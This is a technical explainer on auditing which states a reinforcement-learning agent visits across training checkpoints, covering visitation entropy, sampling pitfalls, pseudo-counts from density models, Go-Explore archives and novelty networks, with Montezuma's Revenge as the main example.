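# Auditing which states a reinforcement-learning agent visits

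## What a visitation audit measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a computer's file system, and receives a numerical reward for what it achieves there. The environment's full condition at a given moment is its state. In a maze, the state includes where the agent stands, which doors are open and where the key lies. The agent picks each action using a rule called its policy, which today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint's weights no longer change, so anyone who has the environment can run it later and record what it does, and each recorded run is called a rollout.

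A visitation audit takes several checkpoints from one training run, lets each act in the environment many times, and records which states each one reaches. This is useful because an agent's score can stay level or rise while the agent stops doing things it used to do. For example, an agent that once solved a maze by two routes may settle on one of them. Its average reward barely changes, and the lost route may go unnoticed until something blocks the remaining one.

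A toy environment shows how the measurements work. From a start state, the path forks into a left and a right corridor, each four states long. Every episode (one run from beginning to end) has five steps, one at the start state and four in the corridor the agent takes. Checkpoint A, saved early in training, goes left in half its episodes, while checkpoint B, saved late in training, goes left in only 1% of its own.

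### The visitation distribution

The basic object is the visitation distribution, or occupancy: the share of its time that a policy spends in each state. It comes in two forms, which Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, define side by side. Write P(sₜ = s) for the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. The average form is the long-run fraction of steps spent in s:

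d(s) = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) Σₜ P(sₜ = s)

The discounted form gives later steps less weight, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step that passes:

d_γ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), with t counted from 0

Discounting comes from the theory of reward, where a reward now is worth more than the same reward later. In an audit, it gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.5 in the fork and the weights rescaled to sum to one over the five steps, the start state gets 52% of the total and the last step 3%, so the results would hardly change if an agent stopped reaching the far end of a corridor. The average form gives every step 20%. Papers also differ in whether they normalize occupancy. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so its occupancy is an expected number of visits and does not sum to one. The figures for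 the fork below all use the average form, with a fresh start after each episode.

Checkpoint A spends 0.2 of its time in the start state and 0.1 in each of the eight corridor states. Checkpoint B also spends 0.2 in the start state, but 0.198 in each state on the right and only 0.002 in each state on the left.

The crudest summary of such a distribution is its support, the set of states with probability above zero. Both checkpoints have a support of nine states, and they still would if B went left only once in a million episodes, so support alone leaves out most of what an auditor wants to know.

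State entropy does better, because it depends on how evenly the visits spread:

H = − Σ d(s) ln d(s)

The entropy H is 2.16 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for A and 1.65 for B. Nats are hard to interpret, so it helps to take the exponential, e to the power H. This gives the effective number of states, which is the number of equally visited states that would have the same entropy. A has about 8.7 effective states and B about 5.2. A policy that always turned right would have exactly 5. The same conversion works for other quantities. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical computer interfaces, gives the entropy of an agent's actions in bits and converts it with a power of two into an effective number of action categories.

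The effective number computed from a sample can't exceed the number of distinct states in that sample, as *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out for state-action pairs. In the fork, A's effective number is slightly below nine only because every episode passes through the start state.

State entropy is different from action entropy, the randomness of the policy's action choices, though the two are easily confused and action entropy takes less compute. A policy that picks every action uniformly at random has the highest possible action entropy, but it may never get through the only door out of its room, which would leave it with poor coverage.

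### Running the audit

Coverage depends on both the policy and the environment, so the auditor has to fix the environment and the start states first. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy that never opens doors, which will explore many rooms if the doors start open but get stuck in one if they start closed. Comparing an early checkpoint in the open building with a late one in the closed building would not show how training changed coverage.

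The rule for choosing actions can also change an audit's result substantially. A network typically produces a score or a probability for each action, and the agent can either take the top action every time, which is greedy selection, or sometimes choose at random. The same paper reports datasets of 100,000 steps each from LavaGap, a small grid room where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap. Across five training runs, the final policies produced between 104 and 116 distinct state-action pairs when acting greedily. The same trained policies produced between 1,288 and 1,450 when one action in five was random. In the fork, checkpoint B under greedy selection would never go left, and its support would drop from nine states to five with no change in the network.

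The auditor also needs a state abstraction, a rule that groups raw states into units one can count, such as rooms or grid cells. Without one, a game with a running clock on the screen would never show the same state twice, and every step would count as new ground. Too coarse a rule has the opposite fault. Group the fork's states by their distance from the start and checkpoints A and B become identical: five cells, each with a fifth of the visits. (Counting what the agent observes instead of the true state brings a related danger, since two places can look alike.)

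A bad grouping can reverse a trend. *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (2015) describes something close to a visitation audit on a simulated robot. It froze successive policies, ran each for 200 moves without further learning, and computed the entropy of the states, actions and rewards. At the fifth policy, the entropy of the rewards fell when they were sorted into two bins but rose steeply when they were sorted into eleven. The same reversal can happen with states, because their entropy is calculated the same way.

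With these choices made, the auditor runs every checkpoint for the same number of episodes, counts the visits to each unit, and compares the counts. Equal numbers matter because longer samples turn up more states, and because entropy estimated from raw counts comes out too low in short samples. The shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/2N for K reachable states and N independent visits. With 1,000 states and 5,000 visits it is about 0.1 nats, which removes nearly a tenth of the effective states; with 50,000 visits it is about 0.01 nats. An auditor who ran the early checkpoint ten times longer than the late one would therefore find a false narrowing of about 9%. Successive steps of an episode are far from independent, so in practice the error is often larger than the formula suggests.

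Even when checkpoints are sampled equally, an audit can miss states the agent rarely visits. Checkpoint B enters the left corridor in 1% of episodes, so a sample of 100 episodes has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, probability of containing no visit to it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one visit takes 299 episodes. The relevant sample size is the number of episodes rather than the 500 steps they contain, because the agent chooses a corridor only once per episode. Statisticians have estimators for the total probability of the outcomes a sample has missed. A simpler precaution is to avoid the word "never", fix a threshold in advance, and treat an option as abandoned when an earlier checkpoint used it regularly and a later one uses it less often than the threshold.

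Auditing an agent's visits takes computing time. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding policies that spread their visits as evenly as possible, and cites the computation that repeated rollouts require as a reason to avoid them. Kulkarni's method avoids rollouts by deriving the reward from the visitation distribution itself, and was tested in deterministic grid worlds. In larger environments, an audit usually has to run the rollouts.

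### Why a training log is not enough

An auditor needs to measure checkpoint coverage, the states that one frozen checkpoint reaches in fresh rollouts, because it can fall when the agent stops visiting some states. Most training runs already log the states the agent passed through, but such a log measures cumulative coverage, everything the agent has reached so far, which cannot fall. Once the agent in the fork has walked down both corridors, the log contains nine states, and the total stays at nine even if the agent stops visiting the left corridor the next day.

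Replacing the log's total with its entropy does not fix the problem. Suppose half the logged episodes came from a policy like A and half from a policy like B. In the pooled log, the agent would go left in 25.5% of episodes, and the entropy would be 2.06 nats, or 7.9 effective states, although no checkpoint behaved that way. Laroche and colleagues show more generally that, under mild conditions, a single fixed policy would reproduce the visits in a dataset gathered by many changing policies. They stress that this policy's occupancy is not the learning agent's, since the learning agent has no single occupancy. In the fork, the fixed policy goes left 25.5% of the time, and the agent may have followed it only briefly or never.

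Looking only at the latest time window of the log is an improvement, since coverage can fall from one window to the next. But the policy still changes within a window, and during training most algorithms mix in random exploratory actions that the finished agent will not take. In LavaGap, the complete training log held 1,343 to 1,421 distinct state-action pairs, about twelve times as many as the final greedy policy produced, though every dataset was 100,000 steps long. Some of this difference may be exploration noise rather than behavior the agent abandoned, given how a little randomness affected the same final policies. Only a greedy rollout of the earlier checkpoints could separate the two.

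The training log is still useful. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a method for explaining agents to people that can use data recorded during or after training. It notes that data recorded during training keep traces of difficulties the agent met while learning, whereas data recorded afterwards represent the learned policy better. It leaves open the option of collecting both, which is sensible for an audit. The log can show that the agent once reached a place, which matters when the saved checkpoints are few and far apart, and fresh rollouts can show whether it still goes there.

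### Which states, and not only how many

One checkpoint might always go left at the fork and another always right. Each visits five states, with an entropy of 1.61 nats and exactly five effective states. Every total is the same for both checkpoints, even though the start is the only state they both visit.

The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard similarity, the number of states in both divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 1/9. An auditor interested in abandonment will also want the share lost, which is the fraction of the earlier checkpoint's states that the later one did not visit. Here it is 4/5. If a later checkpoint keeps all its old states and adds as many new ones, the Jaccard similarity is 0.5 but the share lost is zero.

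States that every episode must pass through inflate the overlap, and *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) excludes the forced starting cell in its maze experiments. Doing the same in the fork would lower the similarity to zero and raise the share lost to 100%. *METTA* compares consecutive episodes of the same agent, not checkpoints, but its results show that an agent can cover more of the maze and still repeat itself more. The agent TrMRL visited 33% of the maze on average, compared with 25% for ECET, but TrMRL's consecutive episodes overlapped completely, with a similarity of 1.00, while ECET's had a similarity of 0.94.

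With more than two policies, an audit can measure how many states each policy visits that no other does. In *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) pool the states visited by several policies, remove one policy, and count the states that disappear. They use this count to train a set of inspection routes that do not duplicate one another. In a simulated orchard, six distinct policies covered 17.84 observation units per inspection, compared with 8.28 for six runs of a single policy. The same method could be applied to checkpoints from one training run, where it would identify states that the agent reached at only one stage of training.

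Any formula that compares only sets of visited states ignores how often each state is visited. The true supports of A and B are the same nine states, so their Jaccard similarity is 1 and the share lost is 0. But if a sample of 100 episodes from B happens to miss the left corridor, the similarity is 5/9 and the share lost is 4/9, so the result depends on whether one rare event appears in the sample. A threshold on frequency helps, and so does comparing the distributions directly. Total variation distance, which Laroche and colleagues mention as a way to measure how far apart two policies are, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. Between A and B it is 0.39, which means about two fifths of the visits have moved. Between B and its mirror image, a checkpoint that goes left 99% of the time, it is 0.78, although the two have the same entropy and support.

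### Unused or lost

Suppose a later checkpoint, C, never goes left. It may have lost the ability to walk the left corridor, or it may still be able to but never enter it. Rollouts from the usual start cannot distinguish these cases, because they never reach the corridor. To find out which is true, a restart test places C at the first state on the left and lets it act.

An option is a region, route or behaviour that has been available to the agent. The agent may still use it, may have stopped using it but still perform well when placed there, or may have lost the ability and fail even when placed there. Ordinary rollouts show which options the agent uses, but only restarting it at an unused option can show whether it has kept the skill. An unused skill may need only a small change to how the agent chooses between options to come back, while a lost one needs retraining.

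The groundwork for this comes from *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which divides states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches with a probability above some small threshold when it follows its own policy from its own start. Off-policy states are those it could reach under some other policy but does not reach under its own. Unreachable states are those no policy can reach from the start. To test agents in off-policy states, the researchers let a different agent or a person play first, then gave the tested agent control midway. With a threshold of 5% per episode, the left corridor is on-policy for checkpoint A and off-policy for B.

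Agents trained on a version of the Atari game Amidar coped badly with small changes. When the experimenters moved the player to a random starting tile, a situation the agents could not have met in training, the agents mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before they had completed a single stretch of track. This failure wasn't forgetting, because the agents had never been able to play from those positions. A restart test therefore needs to run the earlier checkpoint from the same place as a control. We can say the later checkpoint has lost an ability only if the earlier one succeeds where the later one fails.

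Agents can also perform similarly from the usual start states but differently from others. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which agents were trained from 40 start states and tested from 40 new ones reachable from the first set. Agents that learned from more varied stored experience did better from the new starts than those with less varied experience, but about the same from the training starts. They also acted optimally over more of the reachable state space. Rollouts from only the training starts would have missed most of these differences.

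### When narrowing is ordinary

We should expect coverage to fall as an agent learns, because it begins by acting more or less at random and later finds out what works. There is also a mathematical reason. A policy's average reward is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the visitation probability, so it is linear in the visitation probabilities. In the fork, let L be the reward at the end of the left corridor, R the reward at the end of the right, and p the probability of going left. The expected reward is pL + (1 − p)R, which is linear in p and so has a maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. If R is larger, the best policy never goes left, and the drop from 8.7 effective states to 5 comes from the agent maximizing reward, as its designers asked.

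When L = R, every value of p earns the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't keep p at ½, and the agent may drift to one side by accident without lowering its score. Zahavy and colleagues show more generally that some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward, whereas an objective such as maximum entropy can require a random one. The fork's state entropy, for instance, is greatest at p = ½. Someone who wants an agent to keep using both corridors has to specify that separately.

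Common training methods also tend to concentrate the policy. *ENVS* describes an argument by Cui and colleagues about policy-gradient training, in which the agent samples actions and raises the probability of those that did well. If the actions it already favours tend to do well, each update concentrates the policy further, and the agent draws its next samples from that narrower policy. Cui and colleagues found this pattern throughout training with four widely used algorithms. Their argument is about action entropy. How much a drop in action entropy narrows the states visited depends on the environment, but in one like the fork the link is direct.

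Several experiments show that lower coverage can accompany better performance. *POLTER* (2022) presents a method for training agents before they have any task reward. In a simulated walking environment, the method lowered state entropy, most clearly for some kinds of learning algorithm, but improved the agents' later performance. Its developers attribute the improvement to a better starting policy rather than better exploration. In the 2015 robot study, reward rose through the first six policies, but the seventh and eighth, which moved more randomly among states, earned less.

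Still, a narrow policy is not always a good one. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports five training runs in a miniature version of Space Invaders. The final policies of four runs visited between 239,007 and 409,359 distinct state-action pairs and scored between 14 and 19 on average. The fifth run's final policy visited 8,163 pairs and scored 2.28, below the 2.83 of a random policy and far below the 25.17 of the best policy from earlier in the same run. In LavaGap, two final policies visited nearly the same number of pairs, 112 and 116, but scored 0.42 and 0.75. Counting these pairs will identify the failed Space Invaders policy but not the weaker LavaGap one, so an auditor has to look at the score as well.

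Narrowing can affect more than the task score. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares data collected by an earlier, higher-coverage checkpoint of a robot policy with data collected by the final, lower-coverage one. The researchers took 1,000 rollout episodes from each checkpoint, including failures, and added the same 200 expert demonstrations to both sets. They then trained the same model on each set to predict how the robot's surroundings would respond to its actions. The model trained on the earlier checkpoint's data predicted better on held-out episodes.

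## Montezuma's Revenge and visit counts from a density model

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game for the Atari 2600 console in which the player searches a pyramid for keys and treasure. Each of its three levels has 24 rooms. The game suits a visitation audit because the console stores the number of the current room at a fixed memory address. Researchers run the game on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and can read that address at every step. This gives them true room coverage with almost no extra effort, and they can use it to check less direct measures.

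The game is also hard enough that coverage differs between agents. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Points come so rarely that most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero and reached few of the rooms.

Room numbers in the game's memory run from 0 to 23, so an audit that ignores the level number will count a new room on level 2 as an old one on level 1. Between rooms the screen goes black for a few frames, and the room number and the player's position change at different moments. A program that reads both during those frames can record a place where the player never stood, a problem Carlson (2026) had to work around in *TopoExplore*.

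### A map that can only grow

The best-known room map of the game comes from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained two versions of DQN, an agent whose neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. One version received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and the other played for points alone. Both agents saw only the screen, and the researchers used the game's memory only to analyse behavior. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had reached 15 of the 24 rooms on level 1, and the agent without it had reached two.

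The researchers recorded the agent's room at every training step and counted the visits to each room in each epoch of one million frames. Their map shows cumulative coverage, marking every room the agent has visited at least once. If the agent had entered a room often during the tenth epoch and never again, the map at 50 million frames would still include that room, but its visit count would be zero in every epoch after the tenth.

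The paper's main text describes a policy that "consistently navigates through 15 rooms", while its appendix says that the agent has seen a total of 15. The map supports only the statement in the appendix. Testing the stronger claim in the main text would require running the checkpoint saved at 50 million frames and counting the rooms it enters.

One experiment in the same paper suggests that an agent can explore widely without sustaining good performance. The researchers usually trained DQN partly on the total reward the agent went on to collect in each episode (the Monte Carlo return). When they left this return out, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the agent without one, but its performance soon deteriorated.

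The epoch counts would be better evidence that the agent has abandoned a room, though they have the same weaknesses as any time window from a training log. Also, if every step in a room adds one to its count, an agent that learns to cross the room in half the time will halve the count while entering just as often. The share of episodes in which the agent enters the room avoids this problem.

### Why exact counts of screens are nearly always zero

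Few environments provide a room number, so Bellemare and colleagues wanted a visit count that needed only the screen. Counting identical screens does not work. Even after they shrank each frame to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, there were 8^1764 possible images, and a creature moving slightly can produce one the agent has never seen. The exact count for the next frame is therefore almost always zero, whether the agent has just entered a new room or has stood in the old one for an hour.

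A density model can distinguish these cases. It assigns a probability to each possible frame and updates those probabilities as it trains on the frames the agent sees. The researchers used a simple model, context tree switching (CTS), which predicts each pixel from neighbouring pixels above and to the left, then multiplies the pixel probabilities to get the probability of the frame. A familiar room with the creature in a new position gets a fairly high probability because the model assigns high probabilities to most of its pixels.

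### Deriving the pseudo-count

A frame's probability alone does not determine how many times it has appeared. A frame with probability 0.01 could have appeared once in 100 frames or 1,000 times in 100,000. One more sighting would raise the model's probability for the frame more in the first case, because a single extra frame changes a short record more than a long one.

Let ρ be the probability the model gives a frame, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same frame after training on it once more. Now suppose that the model behaves as if it kept a tally, with N̂ sightings of this frame among n̂ frames in total. One more sighting should add one to both numbers:

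ρ = N̂ / n̂

ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(n̂ + 1) = ρn̂ + 1, and solving for the total gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). Multiplying by ρ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0109 after the extra sighting, the pseudo-count is 0.01 × 0.9891 / 0.0009, or about 11, out of a total of about 1,099. These counts match the probabilities, since 11 out of 1,099 is about 0.01 and 12 out of 1,100 is about 0.0109. If the probability had risen only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would have been about 99. The frame starts with the same probability in both cases, but the model has much less left to learn about it in the second.

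In the DQN experiments, the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the frame's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of zero, about 0.015 for 11, and 0.0005 for 10,000.

### When pseudo-counts track true counts

The formula works only if training the model on a frame again does not lower the probability it assigns to that frame. Bellemare and colleagues call such a model learning-positive. If ρ′ is lower than ρ, the pseudo-count is negative, and if the two are equal, it is infinite.

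In a true tally of n frames, one more sighting changes a frequency by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the model's adjustments also have to shrink at that rate. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) add in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* that the model should train on each frame exactly once, in the order the agent saw them.

Bellemare and colleagues worked out what happens to the pseudo-count in the long run. Let N(x) be the true count of frame x and μ(x) its true long-run frequency. Two ratios describe the model's errors. The first, r(x), is the model's probability for x divided by the true frequency. The second, ṙ(x), is the change in the model's probability after one more sighting, divided by the change in the true frequency. If both ratios settle down to fixed values and ṙ(x) is above zero, then

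N̂(x) / N(x) → [r(x) / ṙ(x)] × [1 − μ(x)r(x)] / [1 − μ(x)]

For a rare frame, the last fraction is usually close to one, which leaves r/ṙ. If a model gives the frame half its true frequency but raises that probability five times too much when the frame appears, the resulting count will be about a tenth of the true one. If a model tallies frames directly, with a little smoothing so that unseen frames get some probability, the ratio approaches one for every frame with a frequency above zero.

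A density model can learn the correct probabilities and still produce inaccurate pseudo-counts. The paper gives the example of a model that keeps a running average and, at frame n, moves each probability towards the latest observation by a fraction n to the power −2/3. Its probabilities converge to the true frequencies, but its adjustments shrink too slowly, so it always updates as though it had processed fewer frames than it has. After a million frames, its pseudo-counts are about a hundredth of the true counts, and the proportion keeps falling.

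### The Freeway test

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. They scripted the chicken to wait at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walk upwards for 250,000, and then do both again. The density model had to count the chicken's visits to its start position and its arrivals at the top of the screen. The cars were in different places at each arrival, so most arrivals would have counted as new in an exact count of screens.

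By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero when the chicken first arrived there. It then grew roughly in line with the true count despite the abrupt changes in behavior, and it stayed below the pseudo-count for the start throughout.

However, both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio was not the true ratio of about 109 to 1. The limit formula predicts this, since r/ṙ can differ from one frame to another. An auditor could trust these pseudo-counts to show which of the two places the agent visited less, but not how much less.

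The pseudo-count for the top of the screen also rose slightly during the second waiting period, which was an error because the chicken was at the bottom the whole time. The two scenes share much of the picture, so training the model on one raised the probability it assigned to the other. In an audit, a room the agent has abandoned could likewise appear to gain visits because it resembles a room the agent still uses.

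### Neural density models

CTS is a crude model of images, so Ostrovski and colleagues replaced it with a small PixelCNN, a neural network that also predicts each pixel from earlier ones but can learn more complex patterns. This made it harder to meet the conditions for a valid count. The network learned best with a constant step size, so the changes in its predictions did not shrink as 1/n. Training could also overshoot and make a frame less probable.

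The researchers dealt with both problems by adjusting the prediction gain, PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ. For a frame with a small probability, the pseudo-count is roughly 1 / (exp(PG) − 1). They replaced any negative gain with zero and multiplied the rest by c/√n, where n is the number of training steps so far. They set the constant c to 0.1 because that value gave good game results.

The adjustment makes the size of the count partly a matter of choice. With c = 0.1, a frame with a gain of 1 has a pseudo-count of about 1,000 after 10,000 steps and about 10,000 after a million, even if the model reacts to the frame the same way both times. With c = 1, each figure is about a tenth as large. Ostrovski and colleagues found that their agent performed well with values of c that differed by a factor of ten or even a hundred, so good performance is weak evidence that the counts are on the right scale. The formula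 also returns an infinite count whenever a negative gain is set to zero.

The bonus was still useful. The DQN agent with PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than the one with CTS in 52 of 57 Atari games. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, where the PixelCNN agent's maximum averaged about 2,514 points and the CTS agent's averaged 3,706. A bonus only has to reward rare screens more than common ones, but an audit needs numbers that mean the same thing each time.

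PixelCNN also keeps adapting to recent frames, so its prediction gain never disappears. The agent kept receiving a small bonus for changing rooms, and it routinely returned to one side of a room with torches, though there were no points to collect there. A count from such a model depends on how recently the agent saw a screen as well as how often.

### Comparing checkpoints

Suppose an auditor trains one density model on rollouts from an early checkpoint and another on rollouts from a late one, and the pseudo-count for a screen falls from 400 to 100. The late checkpoint may visit that screen less, but the second density model may also have learned faster, trained for a different number of steps or received its frames in a different order. Gains can also depend on the type of density model, as PixelCNN's were clearly and consistently lower than CTS's on the same stretch of Montezuma's Revenge.

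Using the same model design and number of frames removes only some of these differences, because r and ṙ also depend on the data, which differs between checkpoints. To put the scores on one scale, the auditor can train a single model on one fixed sequence of frames and use it to score frames from every checkpoint. Scoring a frame requires a trial update to find ρ′, so the auditor has to restore the model's original weights after each update.

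To find places the agent has abandoned, an auditor could use the late checkpoint's rollouts as the fixed sequence. Early-checkpoint frames with pseudo-counts near zero are then candidates for screens the late checkpoint no longer produces. This search would miss some abandoned places because pseudo-counts leak between similar scenes, as they did in Freeway. The auditor can check the candidates against the room number in Montezuma's Revenge, or have a person look at the frames in a game without room numbers.

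### Detachment

An exploration bonus can lead an agent to abandon areas it has only partly explored. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. They imagine an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. By chance it enters the west maze first and explores half of it, using up the bonus along the way. A few random actions then take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely. Much of the west maze is still unexplored, but following the path back to its frontier no longer earns the agent a bonus.

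The bonus formula shows how weak the pull becomes. If the agent has passed each point on the western path 10,000 times, each step along it earns 0.0005, while the unseen frame at the end would earn 0.5. The agent could still learn to make the trip for the sake of that last reward if it remembered the way. But neural networks tend to lose old skills while they train on new experience, so it may no longer know how to get there. (A later section follows a loss of this kind in Room 7 of Montezuma's Revenge.)

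Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that detachment is a reason bonus-driven agents did poorly on hard games, but they did not measure it by tracking rooms across checkpoints. An audit could look for rooms that appear in one checkpoint's rollouts and disappear from later ones while unexplored ground remains beyond them. Restarting the agent in those rooms would then help show whether it had lost the relevant skills or stopped using them.

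### Go-Explore's archive

Go-Explore groups similar game states into cells and avoids detachment by keeping an archive, outside the agent's neural network, of every cell it has reached. It repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new cells. In the 2019 version, the program returned to a cell by restoring a saved copy of the game and explored by taking random actions for up to 100 steps. This stage used no neural network. Afterwards, a network learned to play from the best action sequences the search had found.

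For each cell, the archive stores a sequence of actions that leads there, the sequence's length, the saved game state and the score. An auditor can use the list of cells to see what is reachable, and the saved states as starting points for restart tests. Comparing the list with a checkpoint's rollouts shows which cells the checkpoint does not visit.

Random actions from a restored game found those places, and the network trained later may never have visited them, so they are not necessarily abandoned. Abandonment is safer to infer with the variant in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), which trains a network during the search to return to chosen cells. If that network once reached a cell regularly and now cannot, the loss is visible because the archive still holds the cell.

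The archive preserves cells better than the routes to them, because the search replaces a cell's stored action sequence whenever it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score. Studying the replaced routes requires a separate log.

The choice of cells also has a large effect on coverage. The simplest version shrank each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey and treated matching images as one cell. On Pitfall, an Atari game with 255 rooms, many of which look alike, the search found about 22 rooms with these cells and all 255 with cells defined by the room number and the player's position. The 2021 version adjusted the image size and number of shades during the search to suit the frames it was finding, so an auditor who wants to compare cell counts from different times should regroup the states by one fixed rule. Ecoffet and colleagues used a single rule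 in 2019 to compare their two versions on Montezuma's Revenge, counting the cells of both by room, position, level and keys.

A network trained from an archive can still get worse during training. In the 2019 work, the final network sometimes performed badly even though an earlier version had played well. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 13 million frames, tested between 10 and 50 of them from each run, and reported the score of the best one after a second test. This procedure finds a network that plays well, but readers cannot tell from the scores alone which rooms the final network had stopped reaching.

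### Room coverage in 2026

In 2019, Go-Explore reached an average of 35 rooms with image cells after 1.2 billion frames, and 238 with cells based on room and position. Both totals include later levels, so they can exceed the 24 rooms in the first level. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several exploration bonuses on the same, stronger agent. With the CTS pseudo-count, the agent scored about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge within 200 million frames, which matched its scores with newer bonuses. Much of the apparent progress since 2016 had come from better learning algorithms.

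Carlson's 2026 study compares room coverage on level 1 for Go-Explore and TopoExplore, an extension that favours cells around the edge of an unvisited region that the archive already surrounds. Over 50 runs of 60 million frames each, Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs and TopoExplore in 60%. Successful runs took a median of 42 million frames with Go-Explore and 43 million with TopoExplore. TopoExplore led by a median of two rooms at one million frames, but the lead faded by two million, so comparing only the final totals would have missed it.

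| Study | Method | Frames | Distinct rooms reached during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellemare and colleagues | DQN without a bonus | 50 million | 2 |
| Bellemare and colleagues | DQN with CTS pseudo-counts | 50 million | 15 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Go-Explore, image cells | 1.2 billion | 35 on average, over several levels |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Go-Explore, room and position cells | about 600 million | 238 on average, over several levels |
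| Carlson | Go-Explore, room and position cells | 60 million | all 24 on level 1 in 62% of runs |
| Carlson | TopoExplore, room and position cells | 60 million | all 24 on level 1 in 60% of runs |
| Carlson | Agents with neural novelty bonuses | 100 million | 1 to 3 |

Every figure in the table is cumulative. The low result for the neural novelty bonuses needs some caution because Carlson ran one method with 32 parallel games instead of its usual 128 and weighted the other's training objectives differently than the original paper did. The archive methods also had an advantage because they could restore saved games and, in Carlson's runs, searched a version of the game without random disturbances.

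Game scores cannot replace missing records of which rooms the agent visited. Go-Explore discovered a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and collect gems indefinitely, so the score can rise without the player visiting any new rooms. Of the 100 runs with image cells in 2019, 57 completed level 1, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence used the bug. Conversely, in Carlson's runs on Pitfall, a version of TopoExplore that also rewarded visits to tunnels found a median of 78 rooms against Go-Explore's 67, for nearly the same score.

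*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the highest recent scores without game-specific knowledge. Its method averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore with image cells, but the paper does not report room counts. The search runs many copies of the game at once and regularly moves copies to the most promising state, judged by score and then by novelty. To save memory, it deletes saved states that no active copy occupies or descends from. Its record can shrink, unlike Go-Explore's archive, so an auditor would have to log room numbers during the search. A neural network then learns from the sequences the search found, and an auditor would need separate rollouts from its saved checkpoints to see which rooms it visits.

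## Novelty networks checked against true visit counts

Some neural networks can score how unfamiliar a state is without using a density model, so they don't have to meet the conditions such a model must meet. Researchers built these networks to give agents an exploration bonus, but an auditor would want to use the scores as visit counts. In small environments, a program can record the true counts in a table, and researchers have tested the scores against such tables.

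### Random network distillation

The best-known novelty score comes from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two networks that take the same screen as input and output a list of numbers. One, the target, has random weights that never change, so its output for a given screen is arbitrary but always the same. The other, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to copy the target. The novelty score is the squared distance between their outputs:

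score(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

Here f is the predictor and g is the target. The predictor's error is small on familiar screens, because it has trained on them, and usually large on screens unlike any in its training data.

The formula does not include a visit count. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the score is a distance with no fixed unit, and that how quickly it falls depends on how the network learns. The same score could therefore correspond to five visits in one run and five hundred in another.

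### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues proposed a network whose output has a unit. Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips a coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, with the state. The network is trained to predict the stored number from the state, using squared error as the loss. Because the flips are random, a state visited many times has conflicting stored numbers, and the network minimizes its loss by outputting their average. The square of that average is 1 after one visit and close to zero after many, because the +1s and −1s nearly cancel.

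After n visits, the average of the n flips has an expected square of exactly 1/n. Squaring the sum of the flips gives n terms in which a flip is multiplied by itself, and each of these equals 1. The cross terms average zero because the flips are independent. The sum therefore has an expected square of n. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so its square by n², which leaves 1/n.

With four visits, there are three cases:

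| Flips that came up +1 | Average | Square of the average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | −1 or 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 or 3 | −1/2 or 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |

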